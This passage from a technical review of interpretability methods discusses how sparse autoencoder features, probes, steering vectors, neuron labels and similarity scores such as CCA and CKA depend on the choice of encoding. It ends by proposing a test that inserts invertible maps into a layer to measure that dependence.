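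The unstable directions had something in common across runs. A classifier trained to recognize them in one dictionary worked about as well on another, with an F1 score of around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured other runs' unstable features well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many unstable features are different choices of axes within a shared subspace.

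To show that this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 unrestricted features and 20 confined to a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself was much more reproducible.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The effective rank of the unstable features (roughly, the number of directions they use) was 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. All the dictionaries also reconstruct the same activations, so some of the overlap may reflect which directions vary most in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises from a choice of axes.

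If a feature's direction is arbitrary within an r-dimensional subspace, averaging can still recover the subspace. Let a be a unit vector drawn uniformly from that subspace. The average of a is zero, but the average of aaᵀ is the projection onto the subspace divided by r. An analyst can therefore average these products over runs with different random seeds and report the subspace without choosing axes. This average exists because the seeds have a probability distribution.

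Multiple runs can also help in choosing individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as a standard dictionary, and did slightly better on two interpretability benchmarks and slightly worse on two others.

They also tried a reconstruction loss that moves gradually from ordinary distance to distance in whitened coordinates. This reduced instability but substantially lowered explained variance. Some of that drop was inevitable, since explained variance measures error in the original coordinates and the new loss no longer minimizes that error.

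### From a subspace to a direction

Many researchers also want to name the individual directions in a subspace. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists this among the field's common gaps between evidence and conclusion. A probe returns the single most predictive direction for a concept, but the concept may occupy several dimensions. Probes trained on different datasets can then return different directions, each capturing only part of the concept.

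Language models can represent the days of the week, for example, as points around a circle, which needs two dimensions. A probe that separates Monday from Thursday and one that separates weekends from weekdays would probably find different directions in that plane, and neither direction alone would fully represent the day of the week.

Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies a quantity only up to an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. How small the class must be depends on the task. For yes-or-no classification, any invertible affine re-encoding is acceptable because it preserves linear separability. Steering may only require finding the right subspace. Editing one piece of knowledge without affecting others requires identifying the individual directions.

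By this standard, a low training loss doesn't show that an autoencoder has found a model's true features, because different sparse dictionaries can reach similar losses. Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector is the model's own variable for a concept, since the vector may combine several concepts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half the claims could suggest a stronger conclusion than their evidence supported. They attribute this mainly to the field's loose terminology, not to unreliable findings.

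### Similarity scores

Yao and colleagues center the activations, then sort common measurements by which re-encodings preserve them. Every invertible linear map preserves the rank of the activations, the dimension of two subspaces' intersection, and CCA correlations. In general, only rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, CKA, nearest neighbours and the leading principal subspace. Distances and reconstruction errors also change under uniform scaling.

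*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks similarity criteria by strength, from agreement on all distances down to agreement on nearest neighbours. These criteria use only inner products between inputs, so rotations don't affect any of them. But a weaker criterion isn't necessarily invariant to more re-encodings. For example, of the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), the origin's nearest neighbour is (1, 0). Doubling neuron 1 moves that activation to (2, 0), so (0, 1.5) becomes the nearest.

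Shi and colleagues also study a linear autoencoder, whose output layer can undo any invertible map of the hidden layer. They prove that the training procedure determines this map, and so whether distances match between runs. Distances can therefore match between two networks even though the networks' function doesn't determine them. However, several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that don't meet its assumptions.

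Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested similarity measures by rescaling the neurons of pretrained image classifiers in a way that leaves the networks' functions unchanged. A measure of functional similarity should therefore give a perfect score, but none of the eight measures that returned a value was exactly invariant. Two versions of CCA would have been, because they are invariant to every invertible map. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance makes them uninformative for layers with at least as many neurons as the dataset has examples.

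### Neuron labels

Text labels can't be averaged, so an analyst can either choose one basis and label its axes or report the labels from many encodings. Reporting all the labels works well just after a ReLU, where re-encoding only renumbers and rescales the neurons, provided the labelling method doesn't use an absolute threshold such as "activation above 1". Rescaling would change which texts pass such a threshold.

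Under GL(d), the set of labels a neuron receives across all encodings carries almost no information. The re-encoded activation of neuron 1 is a weighted sum of all the original neurons' activations, and the weights can be any numbers that aren't all zero. Neuron 1 therefore receives a label for every nonzero signal that is linearly readable from the layer, and so does every other neuron. In a layer at least as wide as the dataset, these signals can include every possible nonzero pattern of activity across the dataset. Label frequencies would be more informative, but they depend on the chosen distribution of encodings.

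The alternative is to label the axes of one canonical basis, such as independent components or the Local Interaction Basis. The labels then depend on the choice of basis. Where axes are nearly tied, it is safer to label the subspace they span.

Accurate labels don't show that the basis is good. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that automatic labels could still predict very well whether an autoencoder feature was active, even though few of the features reappeared in other runs. Joshi and colleagues likewise classify label accuracy as evidence of correlation. An accurate label predicts when a feature is active, but doesn't show what the feature contributes to the computation.

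| Description | Effect of re-encoding by D | Average over GL(d) | What a frame or canonical form gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe, full-rank activations | weights change, predictions don't | the same probe | the same probe |
| Ridge probe | predictions change | depends on the distribution | a penalty that transforms correctly |
| Difference of means | becomes Dδ | the same vector, carried back | the same vector |
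| Normalized steering vector | strength changes | direction kept, strength arbitrary | an invariant unit of strength |
| Ablated direction | removes a different component | depends on the distribution | a projection that transforms correctly |
| Sparse autoencoder | can find different features | features don't correspond one to one | a canonical loss, with features that still vary by seed |
| Neuron label | can change to that of any readable signal | label frequencies only, which depend on the distribution | one label per canonical axis |
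| CCA | unchanged | the same score | the same score |
| Cosine and CKA | change, except under rotations and uniform scaling | depends on the distribution | whitened cosine, mean squared CCA |

### Invariance or a stated encoding

Armenta argues for replacing hidden activations with something that depends only on the function the network computes. Near almost every input, a ReLU network computes a linear map plus a constant. Armenta's "knowledge matrix" lists how much each input coordinate contributes to each class score under that map, with an extra column for the biases. At almost every input, any two networks that compute the same function near that input have the same matrix, so there is no need to average it over encodings.

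However, the matrix describes the path from input to output and doesn't describe what an intermediate layer represents. In Armenta's tests, it was also worse than ordinary hidden activations for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. The activations did better with five of six detectors and on all 16 attacks.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also propose basing interpretability on symmetries, but theirs mostly concern the match between a model and its user. One requires that when a user translates an input into familiar concepts and predicts the result, the prediction matches the model's translated output. All equivalent encodings produce the same outputs, so this condition can't favour one encoding over another.

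Joshi and colleagues object that this approach doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry makes an actual method fail, and that focusing on symmetries people find natural could hide structure that affects behaviour. The first objection is easier to answer for re-encodings, because we can apply one and measure what happens. The second remains, because full linear invariance discards the axes of ReLU neurons and the effects of noise, which are real properties of a network.

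Yao and colleagues require only that the final claim, such as the probe's accuracy, stay the same when the encoding changes, even if the probe's weights don't. They acknowledge that any claim meets this requirement if the group is small enough, so it is more informative to report the largest group under which the claim holds. When a method has several steps, the most restrictive step usually determines that group. For example, an analyst who estimates a difference of means, compares it by cosine and then scales it by its length can generally rely only on invariance to rotations and shifts.

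Stating the encoding can make a cosine reproducible, because it specifies an inner product, xᵀMy. In the trained encoding, M is the identity. Someone who re-encodes by D can replace M with D⁻ᵀMD⁻¹ and get the same cosine. The analyst still has to justify the choice of M. The inverse second-moment matrix S⁻¹ reflects the data, N⁻¹ reflects the noise, and the gradient matrix G reflects what later layers respond to, though a cosine based on G is undefined for directions those layers ignore.

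Researchers already disagree about such choices. Park and colleagues, as described by Yao and colleagues, choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues reply that directions in high dimensions are often nearly perpendicular, and that whitening can make them so. The angles are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to separate the concepts.

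Only the final claim needs to be invariant. For a cosine between activations, stating and defending a choice of inner product is more useful than averaging over encodings with weights that nobody can justify.

### An insertion test

A practitioner can measure how much a description depends on the encoding as follows.

1. Choose a family of re-encodings. For a claim about the network's function, use the maps that the weights at that site can absorb. For a claim of full linear invariance, use D = R₁ΛR₂, where R₁ and R₂ are random rotations and Λ is a positive scaling with a chosen condition number. Include condition number 1, which tests rotations alone.
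2. Insert D after the layer and D⁻¹ before everything that reads it, and record the activations in between. Confirm that the network's outputs match the originals up to rounding. Use high-precision arithmetic, since large condition numbers amplify rounding errors.
3. Rerun the whole method on the new activations, including any normalization and tuning. If the method uses the next layer's weights, give it WD⁻¹.
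4. Carry the result back to the original coordinates, multiplying steering vectors by D⁻¹ and probes by Dᵀ. Then compare predictions or effects on the network's output. A cosine between the old and new directions would bring back a dependence on the encoding.
5. Repeat the method without D but with a new random seed, to measure its ordinary variation.

The last step matters most for sparse autoencoders, whose features can differ between runs even when the encoding is fixed. Karasan used the same control to show that the rotations, not the random shuffles, flipped the decisions about retrieved texts.

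For a deterministic method, a single change beyond rounding error proves that the description depends on the encoding, but finding no change is weaker evidence. If 59 independent draws of D all leave a verdict the same, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of draws from that distribution would change it. That bound could fail for a different distribution, and random maps rarely come close to the worst case for a particular pair of activations.

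The report should therefore give the family of maps, their condition numbers and the variation between seeds with the result. For a ridge probe, it could state the percentage of held-out inputs whose predicted class changed under maps with condition numbers 1, 5 and 20, and whether the analyst retuned λ each time.
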